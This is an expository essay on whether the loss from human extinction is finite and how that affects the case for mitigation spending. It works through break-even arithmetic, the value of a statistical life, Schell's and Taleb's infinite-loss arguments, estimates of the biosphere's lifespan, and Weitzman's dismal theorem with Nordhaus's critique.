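# If the cost of extinction is finite, are the costs of preventing it still negligible?

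## The question and the arithmetic behind it

Human extinction means that every human being dies and leaves no descendants. Philosophers and economists disagree about how much people should pay to make it less likely, and much of the disagreement is about how large the loss would be. Some writers hold that it would be infinite, as Jonathan Schell did when he wrote about nuclear war in 1982, and that any finite payment to prevent it is therefore worth making. But life on Earth will end some day whatever anyone does, so the future that extinction now would cut off seems to be finite, though it may be very long. If the loss is finite, it is not obvious that the costs of prevention are negligible in comparison.

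The usual argument for paying starts from household insurance. Householders pay a small sum every year to insure against a fire that will probably never happen, because it would ruin them. By the same reasoning, humanity should pay something to make extinction less likely, because extinction is the largest possible loss. The astronomer Martin Rees argued in *Existential Risks*, a 2014 conference paper, that even an unlikely catastrophe justifies "a substantial premium", just as people insure their houses against fire. In the Australian Treasury lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026), Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian politician, observed that people insure against car accidents, sickness and burglary, but societies mostly rely on luck when the whole species is at risk.

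Money spent against extinction can only lower its probability. Economists call this kind of spending self-protection. The spending is still described as a "premium", although, strictly, insurance pays out after a loss.

### The test

The argument involves three quantities. The loss, L, is the value lost if humanity goes extinct now rather than later, when it would otherwise have ended. The premium, C, also called the mitigation cost, is whatever people pay or give up to make extinction less likely. It can include things that never appear in a budget, such as a useful technology that nobody develops. The risk reduction, Δp, is the amount by which the premium lowers the probability of extinction.

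Suppose that value counts by expectation, so that a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing something is as bad as losing a hundredth of it for certain. Then the premium is worth paying when

C < Δp × L

The right-hand side is the expected benefit of the payment. This differs from the expected loss, which is the probability of extinction multiplied by L. For example, in an Australian Treasury lecture, Leigh puts the yearly chance of a house fire at about 1 in 300. If a house is worth $600,000 and a fire would destroy all of it, the expected loss is $2,000 a year. A device that halves the chance of fire is worth $1,000 a year, but one that doesn't reduce it has no value, however much the house is worth.

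Rees (2014), in *The world in 2050 and beyond*, multiplies the probability of an asteroid impact by its consequences to get a premium of a billion dollars a year. This is the expected loss, so it is the most worth paying, and only for protection that removes the whole risk. It may be a fair guide to spending on asteroids, since Rees expects that within this century people could learn to deflect them with a slight nudge some years ahead. An expected loss is a poor guide to spending on misuse of biology, because Rees doubts in his conference paper that anyone can ever be fully secure against it without measures as unpalatable as universal surveillance.

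If the loss L is infinite, Δp × L is infinite for any reduction in risk Δp above zero, so every finite cost C passes. Spending a trillion dollars to reduce the risk by one in a trillion trillion passes, just as spending a dollar to halve it does. RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020) describes the popular form of this idea, in which a reader thinks the human race is priceless and so worth any amount of money. It also describes a reader who rounds the chance of disaster down to zero and pays nothing, so neither reader weighs the cost against the expected benefit.

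If L is finite, the arithmetic comes back. Dividing both sides of the test by L gives

Δp > C/L

If the loss from extinction, L, is finite, a premium C, however small, is worth paying only if it reduces the risk of extinction by at least C/L. This ratio is the break-even reduction, and whoever proposes the premium has to show that it would reduce the risk by more than that.

One can also fix the risk and solve for the loss, L. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) does this for a drastic precaution, a one-year pause in science, which would forgo a year's discoveries along with their dangers. It calculates how valuable the future beyond the present era must be for the benefits and dangers to cancel, measured in years of life for the whole present population at present consumption. If the risks are those implied by the forecasts of superforecasters (people with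 strong records in forecasting contests), the future must be worth roughly 19,000 to 90,000 such years before a pause makes sense. If they are the higher risks implied by subject experts' forecasts, 100 to 500 years are enough. Whether a given L is large enough to justify a pause can therefore depend on whose forecasts are used.

### Two meanings of "negligible"

Calling the cost of prevention negligible can mean that it is small compared with the loss (C/L is close to zero) or that it is small compared with the expected benefit (C is much less than Δp × L). Only the second comparison matters for deciding whether to pay.

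Suppose the premium paid to reduce the risk of extinction is one millionth of the loss extinction would cause. If it lowers the probability of extinction by one billionth, it costs a thousand times its expected benefit. In general, the ratio of the premium to its expected benefit is (C/L)/Δp, where C is the premium, L is the loss and Δp is the reduction in probability. A tiny C/L therefore doesn't show that the premium is small relative to its benefit, because Δp may be even smaller.

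If the loss is infinite, any finite premium is a zero fraction of both the loss and the expected benefit, as long as Δp is above zero. This may be why the shift between the two meanings of "negligible" is so easy to miss. Someone who gives up the infinite loss but still calls the premium negligible needs a new argument, with an estimate of how much the spending lowers the probability of extinction.

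In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) models the best level of spending as depending on three separate quantities, which are the value of the lives at stake, the size of the risk and how far spending lowers it. He ran the model many times with different inputs, always valuing a life at 90 years of average consumption or more. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that the best level of spending averaged a little over 8% of national income. In about a third of the cases it was zero, despite the high value placed on lives, because the risk was negligible or the effort would not have worked.

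Preventing extinction can be worth the cost even when the cost is large. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) calculate how much a society should be willing to give up to avoid extinction caused by artificial intelligence. In one version of their model, avoiding a 10% chance of immediate extinction is worth 87.5% of all consumption, every year. Under the model's assumptions, that payment would be worthwhile even though it would leave people very poor.

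### A worked example

Expressing the test in money requires a price for lives. The usual one is the value of a statistical life, which is what people pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of that cut. If people will each pay $1,000 to lower their risk by 1 in 10,000, the value of a statistical life is $10 million. Economists dispute how to measure it and how widely it applies, but it is good enough for an example.

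Take 8 billion people at $10 million each. The loss is then

L = 8 × 10⁹ × $10⁷ = $8 × 10¹⁶

or 80,000 trillion dollars. A premium of $100 billion is a very small fraction of that, and it breaks even at a reduction of 1.25 in a million. A premium of $10 trillion, about a third of a year's output in the United States, breaks even at 1.25 in ten thousand.

Both inputs are illustrative round figures, 8 billion for the number of people now alive and $10 million for the value of a statistical life in the United States. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gave $9.1 million for 2012 and, in its current version, gives $14.2 million for 2025. With the newer figure, the $100 billion premium breaks even at a risk reduction of about 0.9 in a million. People in poorer countries pay less for the same cut in risk, and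 using their lower values would raise the break-even reduction. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal article on particle accelerators and the end of the world, multiplies $5 million a life by 6 billion people to get $3 × 10¹⁶, which raises the break-even reduction for $100 billion to about 3.3 in a million. None of these changes alters the result by as much as a factor of ten.

Whether 1.25 in a million is a low bar depends on how much risk there is to remove. In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, the superforecasters' figures imply a yearly extinction risk of 1.6 in a million during a dangerous period that may lie ahead. If $100 billion bought protection for a single year of that period, it would have to remove more than three quarters of that year's risk to break even. The $10 trillion premium could not break even, because the reduction it needs is far larger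 than the entire risk. The experts' figures imply a yearly risk of about 229 in a million, so $100 billion would need to remove only about 0.5% of it, and $10 trillion a little over 50%. Protection that lasts for decades covers more risk, so it meets the break-even threshold more easily.

*Costs of extinction risk mitigation*, from AI Impacts, estimates what it would cost to lower the probability of extinction by 0.01%. If that means one chance in ten thousand, the reduction is worth $8 trillion at the loss assumed above. All such figures are rough, but AI Impacts points out that cost-benefit analysis can still give a firm answer if the benefits exceed the costs by a very wide margin. For the cost to be negligible in this sense, C must be far below Δp × L even for pessimistic guesses at Δp.

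Real proposals do not always have such a wide margin. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley consider a decade of American spending against nuclear war, pandemics and disasters caused by artificial intelligence. They estimate that it would cost less than $400 billion and lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. A catastrophe here is an event that kills at least 5 billion people, so the category is wider than extinction. On their cautious assumptions, the reduction saves 181,500 American lives in expectation, worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each. They then discount this value, because later benefits get less weight than present ones. At 7% a year over ten years, it falls to $646 billion.

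The programme passes the test because its cost is about 62% of the expected benefit. That cost is about 0.06% of the loss that such a catastrophe would bring to Americans. If the programme reduced the risk by only 0.05 percentage points, it would fail the test, even though the ratio of cost to loss would be the same. The figure for the fall in risk, Δp, is Shulman and Thornley's judgement. They defend 0.1 percentage points by asking the reader to imagine a vast number of worlds that fit the present evidence, and to agree that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They think 0.5 points is a better estimate, which would make the benefits more than five times the costs.

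### Whose loss counts

The example counts only people now alive. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* starts from 10 billion deaths and then adds the people who would have lived later. If the population stays at 10 billion and about one in a hundred people is replaced each year, 10¹⁷ people would live over a billion years, ten million times the number of immediate deaths. At $10 million each, their lives would be worth $10²⁴, and the break-even reduction for a $100 billion premium would drop from 1.25 in a million to one in ten trillion. The paper then raises the awkward question of who would bear this extra cost, since the people it counts would never exist.

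On the total view, an outcome is better the more well-being it contains, including the well-being of people who would not otherwise exist. L then includes the well-being of the generations that extinction would prevent, and if their lives would have been good, that well-being makes up nearly all of L.

On the person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. Extinction is still terrible, because it kills everyone alive. But people who are never born because of it lose nothing, so L stays close to its value in the worked example.

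Rees illustrates the difference with a question from the philosopher Derek Parfit: how much worse is a disaster that kills all of humanity than one that kills 90%? Some people would say about 10% worse, going by the number of deaths. Others would say incomparably worse, because only extinction rules out everyone who might have lived later.

Cremer and Kemp, who study existential risk themselves, argue that defining the danger as the loss of a vast quantity of value ties the whole field to one group's ethics, which most people do not share. This objection applies to anyone who counts future lives in L and presents the result as neutral. It has less force against the test itself, because someone who rejects the total view can still apply the test to the people now alive.

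### Four answers

The main positions on the size of the loss give four different answers to what a premium has to achieve.

- **The loss is infinite.** Any reduction above zero justifies any finite premium.
- **The loss is finite but overwhelming.** The future could hold so many lives that the break-even reduction is close to zero even for enormous premiums. Shulman and Thornley complain that this argument "overshoots", since it would impose extreme costs on present people for minuscule reductions in risk. It also invites the charge of fanaticism, the view that a tiny probability of a large enough gain or loss can outweigh any certain, modest one.
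- **The loss is finite and modest.** The hazard rate, which is the probability of extinction per year or per century given survival until then, may stay high, so that a humanity saved today would probably not last long anyway. A discount rate can have a similar effect by giving distant centuries almost no weight.
- **The loss is finite, and to be priced like other fatal risks.** Governments already put a value on small cuts in the risk of death when they regulate roads or pollution, and they could treat extinction in the same way. The sums need not be small. At $10 million a life, as Jones calculates, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than the United States produces per head in a year.

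## The view that the loss is infinite

In *The fate of the Earth* (1982), the American journalist Jonathan Schell argued that people should respond to the possibility of extinction by nuclear war as though it were certain, although he did not claim to know that such a war would kill everyone. The risk may be a fraction, he wrote, but the stake is "humanly speaking, infinite, and a fraction of infinity is still infinity". He concluded that nobody has a right to gamble with it.

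Schell argued that every other risk falls within human life, where people can fail at one purpose and go on to another. Extinction would end all purposes at once, so he refused to put it on the same scale. He also separated the loss of the people now alive from the loss of everyone who would have followed. A nuclear war could kill billions but leave a few million survivors, who may one day repopulate the Earth. If a substance instead sterilised everyone and did no other harm, nobody's life would be shortened, but humanity would gradually die out. Schell thought that losing all future generations in this way was in a sense an even larger loss than the deaths of everyone alive.

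If those generations could go on without end, each adding something of value, their total value would have no limit. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, give this thought a mathematical form. They measure harm by adding up destruction over the time it lasts:

H = ∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt

Here h(t) is the rate of loss at time t, and T is how long the loss lasts. Damage that costs a town $10 million a year for five years adds up to $50 million. If the loss never stops or shrinks, H is infinite, and so is H multiplied by any probability above zero. Taleb and colleagues say that gains are necessarily finite, so no gain can make up for such a risk.

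They call an outcome from which nobody can recover "ruin". They want anyone who proposes an action with a suspected risk of ruin to show, with near certainty, that it is safe. They apply this rule to genetically modified crops, because the crops could spread through whole ecosystems. They would use ordinary cost-benefit analysis for harm that stays local, which is how they classify the risk from small amounts of nuclear power.

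### From "irreversible" to "infinite"

A loss that nobody can undo is irreversible, but it is infinite only if its total grows past every limit. If a fire destroys a painting that would have crumbled in 500 years anyway, the loss is irreversible but amounts to 500 years of the painting. Even a loss that goes on forever can have a finite total if the amount lost each year shrinks fast enough, just as 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 2.

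Extinction is certainly irreversible, but the loss is infinite only if humanity would otherwise last forever, or at least produce value without limit. Taleb and colleagues come close to admitting this when they discuss the risk of crossing a road. They don't treat a pedestrian's death as ruin, partly because "a human life is bounded in duration". The same reason applies to the species if its duration is bounded too. They add that sustainability means making systems as close to immortal as possible, but a system that lasts a very long time still has a finite life.

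They also argue that harm "diverges to infinity" as destruction approaches 100%, because the value of the future would be lost. Killing everyone is much worse than killing 99% if the remaining 1% could rebuild, so the harm jumps at the point of extinction. The size of that jump is the value of the lost future, which is infinite only if that future was already worth an infinite amount.

When harm is measured over all future time, even a small permanent harm is infinite if it continues at a steady rate. The neurologist Steven Novella raised this possibility in *Nassim Taleb, The Precautionary Principle, and GMOs* (2014). Taleb and colleagues avoid this result by also requiring that the harm spread through a whole system, but that condition doesn't follow from the formula. The claim that gains are always finite doesn't follow from it either. If people wipe out a disease for good, and humanity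 lasts for ever, the gain is infinite by the same measure.

### When life on Earth will end

The Sun grows brighter as it ages because fusing hydrogen makes its core denser, which speeds up fusion. In about 5 billion years, the Sun will swell into a red giant and probably swallow the Earth. But Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026) explain in *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere* that the brightening threatens life much earlier.

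Part of the threat comes from a process that keeps the climate stable. Rain takes carbon dioxide out of the air and reacts with rock. Rivers then carry the carbon to the sea, where it settles as sediment, and volcanoes later return it to the air. In a warmer climate the reaction speeds up and removes more carbon dioxide, which offsets some of the warming. But plants need carbon dioxide to grow. Eventually they either starve without it or, if it stays in the air, die of heat.

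As plants die off, the atmosphere will lose its oxygen. In *The future life span of Earth's oxygenated atmosphere*, Ozaki and Reinhard (2021) ran a model of the Earth's chemistry and climate about 400,000 times with different settings, from 600 million years ago to the present. They kept the 4,787 runs that ended with roughly today's air, temperature and seawater, and continued those into the future. On average, oxygen stayed above 1% of its present level for another 1.08 billion years, give or take 0.14 billion. It stayed above 10% for almost as long, because the final drop is steep. People could not breathe at either level. When they held the Sun's brightness constant in the model, the long decline disappeared.

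Plants may survive longer than that. Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024), in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*, point to recent evidence that the reaction between rain and rock depends only weakly on temperature. If so, carbon dioxide falls more slowly and even recovers for a time, and land plants last until heat kills them in 1.6 to 1.86 billion years. The later date assumes plants can stand 65 °C. One grass that grows on hot ground can, with the help of a virus-infected fungus.

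*Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan* (2025) also considered reactions on the ocean floor and swings in volcanic activity, and found that they were unlikely to bring the date much closer. Haqq-Misra and Wolf used a more detailed, three-dimensional climate model and got 1.35 to 1.87 billion years, depending on how the rocks respond and what plants can tolerate. Oxygen might then also last longer than Ozaki and Reinhard estimated, since in their model it disappears largely because plants run short of carbon dioxide.

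In 1982, the year Schell's book was published, James Lovelock and Michael Whitfield estimated that plants would survive for only another 100 million years. Later estimates range from about 500 million to almost 1.9 billion years and could well change again, but they are all finite. They apply to land plants and the animals that depend on them. Microbes could survive for longer, but people who rely on the natural environment would die out with the plants.

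For a humanity that stays on an unmodified Earth, extinction now therefore costs the difference between an early end and a late one:

L = V(late end) − V(end now)

where V is the total value of human history up to its end. If each year adds the same value, L is at most one or two billion times a year's value. It may be far less, because humanity may die out sooner for other reasons, and some economists give later years less weight.

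Humanity must end eventually, but ending now would still be a loss. Consider a woman of 30 with a deadly infection that antibiotics would cure. With treatment, she will live to 80. She dies in both cases, so treatment gains her 50 years of life. That is a strong reason to treat her, even though medicine can only postpone her death. But losing those years would be a finite loss, so preventing it wouldn't justify spending the hospital's whole budget on her.

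When she dies, other people remember her and carry on what she began, but after extinction nobody would. That difference may make extinction a much larger loss, as Schell thought, but it doesn't lengthen the time humanity would otherwise have had.

### Whether the future could be infinite

People might outlast the Sun. Harry (2026), in *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun*, works out how engineers could keep the Earth habitable without anyone having to leave. A giant shade would block the ageing Sun, and reactors floating in the atmospheres of the giant planets would fuse hydrogen and helium to power artificial sunlight. Those planets hold about 4.9 × 10⁴⁰ joules of suitable fuel, and the Earth receives about 5.4 × 10²⁴ joules of sunlight a year. The fuel would last for

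4.9 × 10⁴⁰ ÷ 5.4 × 10²⁴ ≈ 9.1 × 10¹⁵ years

or 9.1 quadrillion years, millions of times longer than the natural limit. Collecting gas from between the stars might stretch this to about 1.5 × 10³¹ years. The plan has obvious dangers. If the shade failed, life on Earth would die within hours. But even if everything worked, the answer would still be a stock of fuel divided by the amount used each year, which is always finite. Settling other solar systems adds more stocks of fuel, so it moves the limit without removing it.

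An infinite future would need either unlimited energy or some way to live for ever on a limited supply. *Dark Energy and Life's Ultimate Future* describes the physicist Freeman Dyson's proposal for living on a limited supply. The proposal assumes a universe that expands for ever at a slowing rate. Living things, or machines that carry on their thinking, would hibernate for longer and longer periods. Each new thought would use less energy than the one before, so an endless series of thoughts could use only a finite amount of energy in total.

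The physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman rejected this in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*. They argued that any civilisation can gather only a finite amount of energy and information, however the universe expands. A mind with finite memory must either erase old thoughts to make room for new ones, which takes energy, or eventually repeat itself. If the expansion keeps speeding up, life also can't stay below a certain temperature without using energy, so the energy needed for each thought can't keep falling forever.

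Dyson replied that the core of his argument survives if the minds work like analog computers, using continuous quantities instead of digits. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) notes that the argument still fails if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating. In *Universal Limits on Computation*, Krauss and Starkman calculate that this acceleration limits the total information anyone can ever process. If consciousness is a kind of computation, that means every civilisation has a finite life.

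Astronomers are less sure than they were that the acceleration will continue, because recent surveys of galaxies suggest that dark energy, which drives it, may be weakening. According to *Principle of no paradoxical Universe* (2026), dark energy could regain its strength and tear the universe apart, fade almost to nothing, or turn negative and make the universe collapse. In *The Lifespan of our Universe*, Luu, Qiu and Tye (2025) fitted a model in which the universe collapses 33 billion years after the Big Bang, about 19 billion years from now. The physicist Frank Tipler thought that a civilisation could draw enough energy from a collapse to experience endless time, but it would first have to colonise the entire universe. Fading dark energy seems more favourable to Dyson's plan, although Krauss and Starkman's argument about finite energy would still apply.

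Endless energy would not be enough either. If the chance of extinction stays at one in a million a year, humanity lasts a million years on average, even in a universe that never ends. To have any chance of surviving for ever, people would have to keep lowering the yearly risk fast enough that its sum over all future years is finite.

*Eternal inflation, black holes, and the future of civilizations* suggests, as a consolation, that a civilisation that can't last for ever could send its knowledge to others and become one branch of an infinite "tree" of civilisations. Humanity would still be extinct under the definition used here, because the civilisations that received its messages would not be its descendants.

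All this makes an infinite human future look very unlikely, but new discoveries in physics could change that. Someone who gives an infinitely valuable future even one chance in a billion can argue that the expected loss from extinction is infinite, because a billionth of infinity is infinity. Better astronomy can't settle the matter, since no measurement will reduce that chance to exactly zero. (The economist Martin Weitzman's theorem about climate change also derives an unlimited expected loss from uncertainty, but in a different way.) This version of the view survives the objection that life on Earth will end, but its defenders still have to show how it can guide decisions.

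### Choosing when the stakes are infinite

If any reduction in risk justifies any finite premium, people would have to keep paying until paying more would make extinction more likely. Hardly anyone who calls the loss infinite recommends this.

If the loss is infinite, we also can't rank projects by expected value. Suppose one project cuts the probability of extinction from 10% to 1%, and another, at the same price, cuts it from 10% to 9.999%. The first is obviously better. But 9% of infinity and 0.001% of infinity are both infinite, so the two projects have the same expected benefit.

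A defender of this view could give up expected value and aim to make extinction as unlikely as possible, considering costs only when two options are equally safe. That rule gives the right answer about these projects, but it would also require people to give up every comfort to reduce the chance of extinction by one in a trillion trillion. Applying it also requires knowing how likely extinction is under each option, and Schell's advice to treat a possible extinction like a certain one leaves those probabilities out.

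The philosopher and social scientist Jon Elster describes a further problem in *Pascal and decision theory* (2003). Suppose that in a plausible climate model, humanity goes extinct unless people burn far less fossil fuel. If no finite gain can outweigh extinction, they should cut back drastically, whatever the benefits of the fuel. Now suppose that in an equally plausible model of society, those cuts cause an economic collapse, then a nuclear war, and then a nuclear winter that kills everyone. Both choices then risk an infinite loss, so the argument supports not cutting back as strongly as it supports cutting back.

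Elster compares this with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a small chance of an infinite reward justifies any earthly sacrifice. The standard reply is that there might be many gods, and some might punish people for that belief. An infinite reward doesn't help anyone choose between them. Likewise, treating extinction as an infinite loss doesn't help people choose between two policies that each carry some risk of it. They have to compare the probabilities, and they can do that just as well if the loss is finite.

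Taleb and colleagues write that people must do everything they can to avoid ruin, but they also warn that new action against a threat may create new dangers for the whole system. They would usually rather remove the cause of a threat than add another intervention. Their principle therefore strongly supports one kind of premium, giving up a dangerous technology and its benefits. It gives much less support to funding a new protective technology, such as a system to deflect asteroids.

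### The ruin argument

Taleb and colleagues have another argument, which works without an infinite loss. A risk that looks reasonable when people take it once may be a very bad one to take repeatedly. If each exposure brings ruin with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of ruin over n exposures is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a risk of 1 in 10,000, this gives:

| Number of exposures | Probability of ruin |
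|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 50,000 | 99.3% |

People who take a 1 in 10,000 risk of ruin 10,000 times have a 37% chance of avoiding ruin. Ruin becomes certain only if they keep taking the same risk forever. Taleb and colleagues nevertheless conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if ruin were inevitable.

That claim is too strong for a finite number of exposures. If each of n exposures carries a probability p of ruin, the total probability of ruin is at most n × p. If physicists repeated an experiment with a one-in-a-trillion risk every year for a billion years, the total risk would be about one in a thousand. The risk may also shrink as people learn. If it starts at 1 in 10,000 and halves with each repetition, the total never exceeds 2 in 10,000, however many repetitions there are.

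Larger risks are alarming even if the loss is finite. A civilisation that runs a 1 in 10,000 risk of ruin every year has about one chance in 22,000 of lasting 100,000 years, a tiny part of the time the Earth has left. Reducing such a risk can also be worth more than it first appears. Halving it to 1 in 20,000 a year lowers the probability of ruin over 10,000 years from 63% to 39%, though people have to pay for the protection throughout that time.

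The argument is most useful against the habit of rounding small risks down to zero. Someone who treats every 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction as negligible will accept every venture that carries one, and will probably cause extinction before the ten thousandth. A large finite loss is enough to show what is wrong with this policy. At the loss of $8 × 10¹⁶ in the earlier worked example, each such chance has an expected cost of $8 trillion, and someone who counts that cost every time will refuse nearly every such venture.

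Maximizing expected value can lead to ruin. A gamble might have a 51% chance of doubling the value of the whole future and a 49% chance of causing extinction. Taking it raises expected value by 2%, so someone who maximizes expected value accepts it every time it is offered. After ten rounds, humanity has about a 0.1% chance of having survived. Anyone who finds this unacceptable has a reason to give survival more weight than expected value does, but the extra weight need not be infinite.

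### Critics, and Read's replies

Novella agrees that tolerance for risks to humanity's survival should be close to zero, but he would make exceptions. For example, he would accept a one-in-a-trillion chance of creating a black hole that swallows the Earth if the experiment could lead to cheap, clean fusion power. If the loss is $8 × 10¹⁶, which counts only people now alive, the expected cost is $80,000, and he is plainly right. If the loss is $10²⁴, which counts people over the next billion years, the expected cost is $1 trillion. Fusion power might well be worth more than that, but someone would have to check. If the loss is infinite, no finite benefit could justify the experiment, however small the risk.

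Novella also complains that Taleb and colleagues leave out the risks of the alternatives. Banning modified crops, for example, means relying more on other ways of growing food, which may be more dangerous. Alan Forrester extends this argument in *Criticising Taleb's Precautionary Principle Paper*, drawing on the physicist David Deutsch. He argues that people's existing knowledge may already contain mistakes that could destroy civilisation, so avoiding new ideas is not safe either. People need to find new ideas to correct those mistakes in time.

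Taleb and colleagues want people to try new ideas on a small scale, where mistakes stay local and others can learn from them. This answers the charge that their principle would stop all progress. But the approach doesn't help with a danger that nobody can study safely on that scale, or one that may arrive before the experiments have produced an answer.

Rupert Read, the philosopher who co-wrote the paper, replies to several objections of this kind in *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning*. Critics say that the precautionary principle would paralyse people, because leaving the house is risky. Read answers that staying at home for ever is also risky, for example because of the lack of exercise, and that precaution has to consider the dangers of every option.

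Some fear that the principle would make people prepare for absurd threats, such as a vengeful giant pumpkin. Read replies, drawing on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, that a doubt needs some grounds before anyone has to take it seriously. He says that no formula separates real threats from mad ones, and people must use their judgement.

That settles the pumpkin case, but it helps less with Novella's black hole if physicists have a real reason to think it possible and an equally good reason to think it extraordinarily unlikely. Dismissing the danger because it is so unlikely relies on its probability, which was supposed not to matter when the loss is infinite.

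Read also refuses to choose between two grave risks, such as dangerous climate change and uncontrolled economic collapse, or modified crops and heavy use of pesticides. He wants people to look for alternatives that avoid both, such as organic farming. This is good advice when such an alternative exists, but in Elster's case there may be none, and even the time spent looking may carry a risk. To find what Read calls "genuinely safe(r) alternatives", people also have to compare how likely each option is to end in disaster.

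## Unlimited expected loss in climate economics, and the effect of a limit

Schell and Taleb arrived at an infinite loss by treating humanity's future as endless. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman compared only two dates, the present and a time about two centuries away. He argued that uncertainty about the climate can make the expected loss unlimited even over that span, and called this result the "dismal theorem". If he is right, the expected loss can be unlimited even though life on Earth will end some day.

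The catastrophes in his model are collapses in consumption, which here means what people have left to live on after the damage from climate change. The worst would end civilisation, which he doesn't distinguish from extinction.

### How the theorem works

Weitzman's argument begins with climate sensitivity, which is how much the Earth eventually warms if the carbon dioxide in the air doubles. He pooled 22 studies from the 2007 report of the UN's climate panel. They suggested a chance of about 5% that climate sensitivity exceeds 7 °C, and about 1% that it exceeds 10 °C. Warming may also release methane from thawing soils, causing further warming, so he raised the figures to 5% for more than 10 °C and 1% for more than 20 °C. He called these estimates "unbelievably crude", but his argument depends less on the exact numbers than on how quickly the probabilities shrink as the outcomes get worse.

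A probability distribution has a fat tail if the chance of an extreme outcome falls more slowly than exponentially as the outcome gets more extreme. Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, compares a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed distribution of warming. In both, the chance of warming of at least 4.5 °C is about 10%. The chance of at least 20 °C is about 1 in 22,000 in the thin-tailed distribution and about 1 in 60 in the fat-tailed one. Pindyck knows of no data that could show which kind is right.

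Weitzman thought fat tails were hard to avoid. Suppose the future growth or decline of consumption follows a bell curve, which has thin tails, but people have to estimate the curve's width from a limited number of observations. They can't rule out that it is much wider than it looks, and averaging over all the possible widths gives a distribution with fat tails. More observations lower the estimated probability of extreme outcomes, but no finite number makes the tails thin.

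The theorem also relies on marginal utility, the gain in well-being from a little more consumption. An extra bowl of rice matters more to someone who is starving than to someone who is well fed. Economists often use the formula

marginal utility = 1/c^η

where c is consumption as a fraction of today's and η measures risk aversion. Pindyck uses values of 2 and 3 for η, which he considers well within the consensus. If η is 2, marginal utility quadruples when consumption halves. At 1% of today's consumption it is 10,000 times as high as today, and it grows without limit as consumption approaches zero.

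Weitzman then asked how much people should give up today for one extra unit of future consumption that is sure to arrive whatever the climate does. The calculation multiplies the marginal utility at each level of future consumption by the probability of that level, then adds the results. With a fat tail, the probabilities shrink more slowly than marginal utility grows as consumption approaches zero, so the total is infinite, even if later benefits are given less weight.

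### A worked case with a floor

The following illustration uses invented probabilities. Suppose the chance that consumption falls below a fraction x of today's level is x. There is then a 50% chance that people lose more than half of what they have, and a 1% chance that they lose more than 99%. Let η be 2, so that marginal utility is 1/c². The expected marginal utility is

∫₀¹ (1/c²) dc = ∞

Now suppose that marginal utility stops rising once consumption falls to a floor, D. Consumption is below the floor with probability D, and marginal utility there is 1/D², so this part contributes D × 1/D² = 1/D. The part above the floor contributes 1/D − 1. Together they give

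2/D − 1

The answer is 199 with a floor at 1% of today's consumption and 19,999 with a floor at 0.01%. The two versions differ only in how much an extra unit of consumption is worth to people left with less than 1% of today's level, but this makes the second answer about a hundred times larger.

These figures give the value of only the first unit set aside. Each further unit makes people poorer today and better off in a catastrophe, so the next unit is worth less to them. In the illustration without a floor, the best total to set aside is a third of today's consumption, even though the first unit is worth an infinite amount. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, reports that several economists dismissed the theorem for this reason.

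Millner is not convinced, because nobody can store consumption so that it is certain to survive a climate catastrophe. Cutting emissions only changes the probabilities. If it leaves the tail as fat as before, it may be best to spend everything. Using a standard formula for climate damage and a theoretical distribution of climate sensitivity, he finds that this happens whenever η is above 1.5. His doubt applies even more to extinction, since stored goods are useless if everyone is dead.

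### Weitzman's own limit

Weitzman did not think society should spend everything it has on the climate. He set a lower limit on consumption, which he called D for "death", and derived it from a parameter λ that resembles the value of a statistical life but applies to civilisation or even to all life on Earth.

One can read λ as the loss in years of consumption. Conventional estimates value a person's life at roughly 100 years of that person's consumption. If η is 2, the floor is about 1% of today's consumption when λ is 100, and about 0.1% when λ is 1,000. Weitzman presumed that civilisation was worth far more than 100 years of consumption, but he had no way to measure its value.

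His formulas also show how large a premium is worth paying. If η is 2 and the premium removes a risk of catastrophe with probability Δp, the largest share of a year's consumption worth giving up is

(Δp × λ) / (1 + Δp × λ)

The top line is the expected benefit, Δp × L, where L is the loss in years of consumption. The bottom line accounts for the fact that giving up consumption hurts more as people get poorer. Weitzman worked out one case, a 0.5% risk with a λ of 1,000, and got about 83%. The other rows follow from the same formulas.

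| λ, in years of consumption | Floor, as a share of today's consumption | Most worth paying to remove a 0.5% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 5% |
| 100 | 1% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 83% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 98% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 99.98% |

The payment is always less than everything, but if λ is large enough, the difference hardly matters.

### Nordhaus on the conditions

The economist William Nordhaus, who built one of the best-known models of climate and the economy, thought the theorem applied to few real situations. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he points out that a fat tail alone does not make the expected loss infinite. Marginal utility must also grow without limit as consumption approaches zero, and fast enough to outweigh the falling probabilities.

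He finds unlimited marginal utility absurd because it would require society to spend $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid however unlikely the impact was, even if its probability were 1 in 10^1,000,000. In reality, he says, societies tolerate a tiny risk of total ruin if removing it would be ruinously expensive. The objection also applies to Schell's argument, which has the same consequence.

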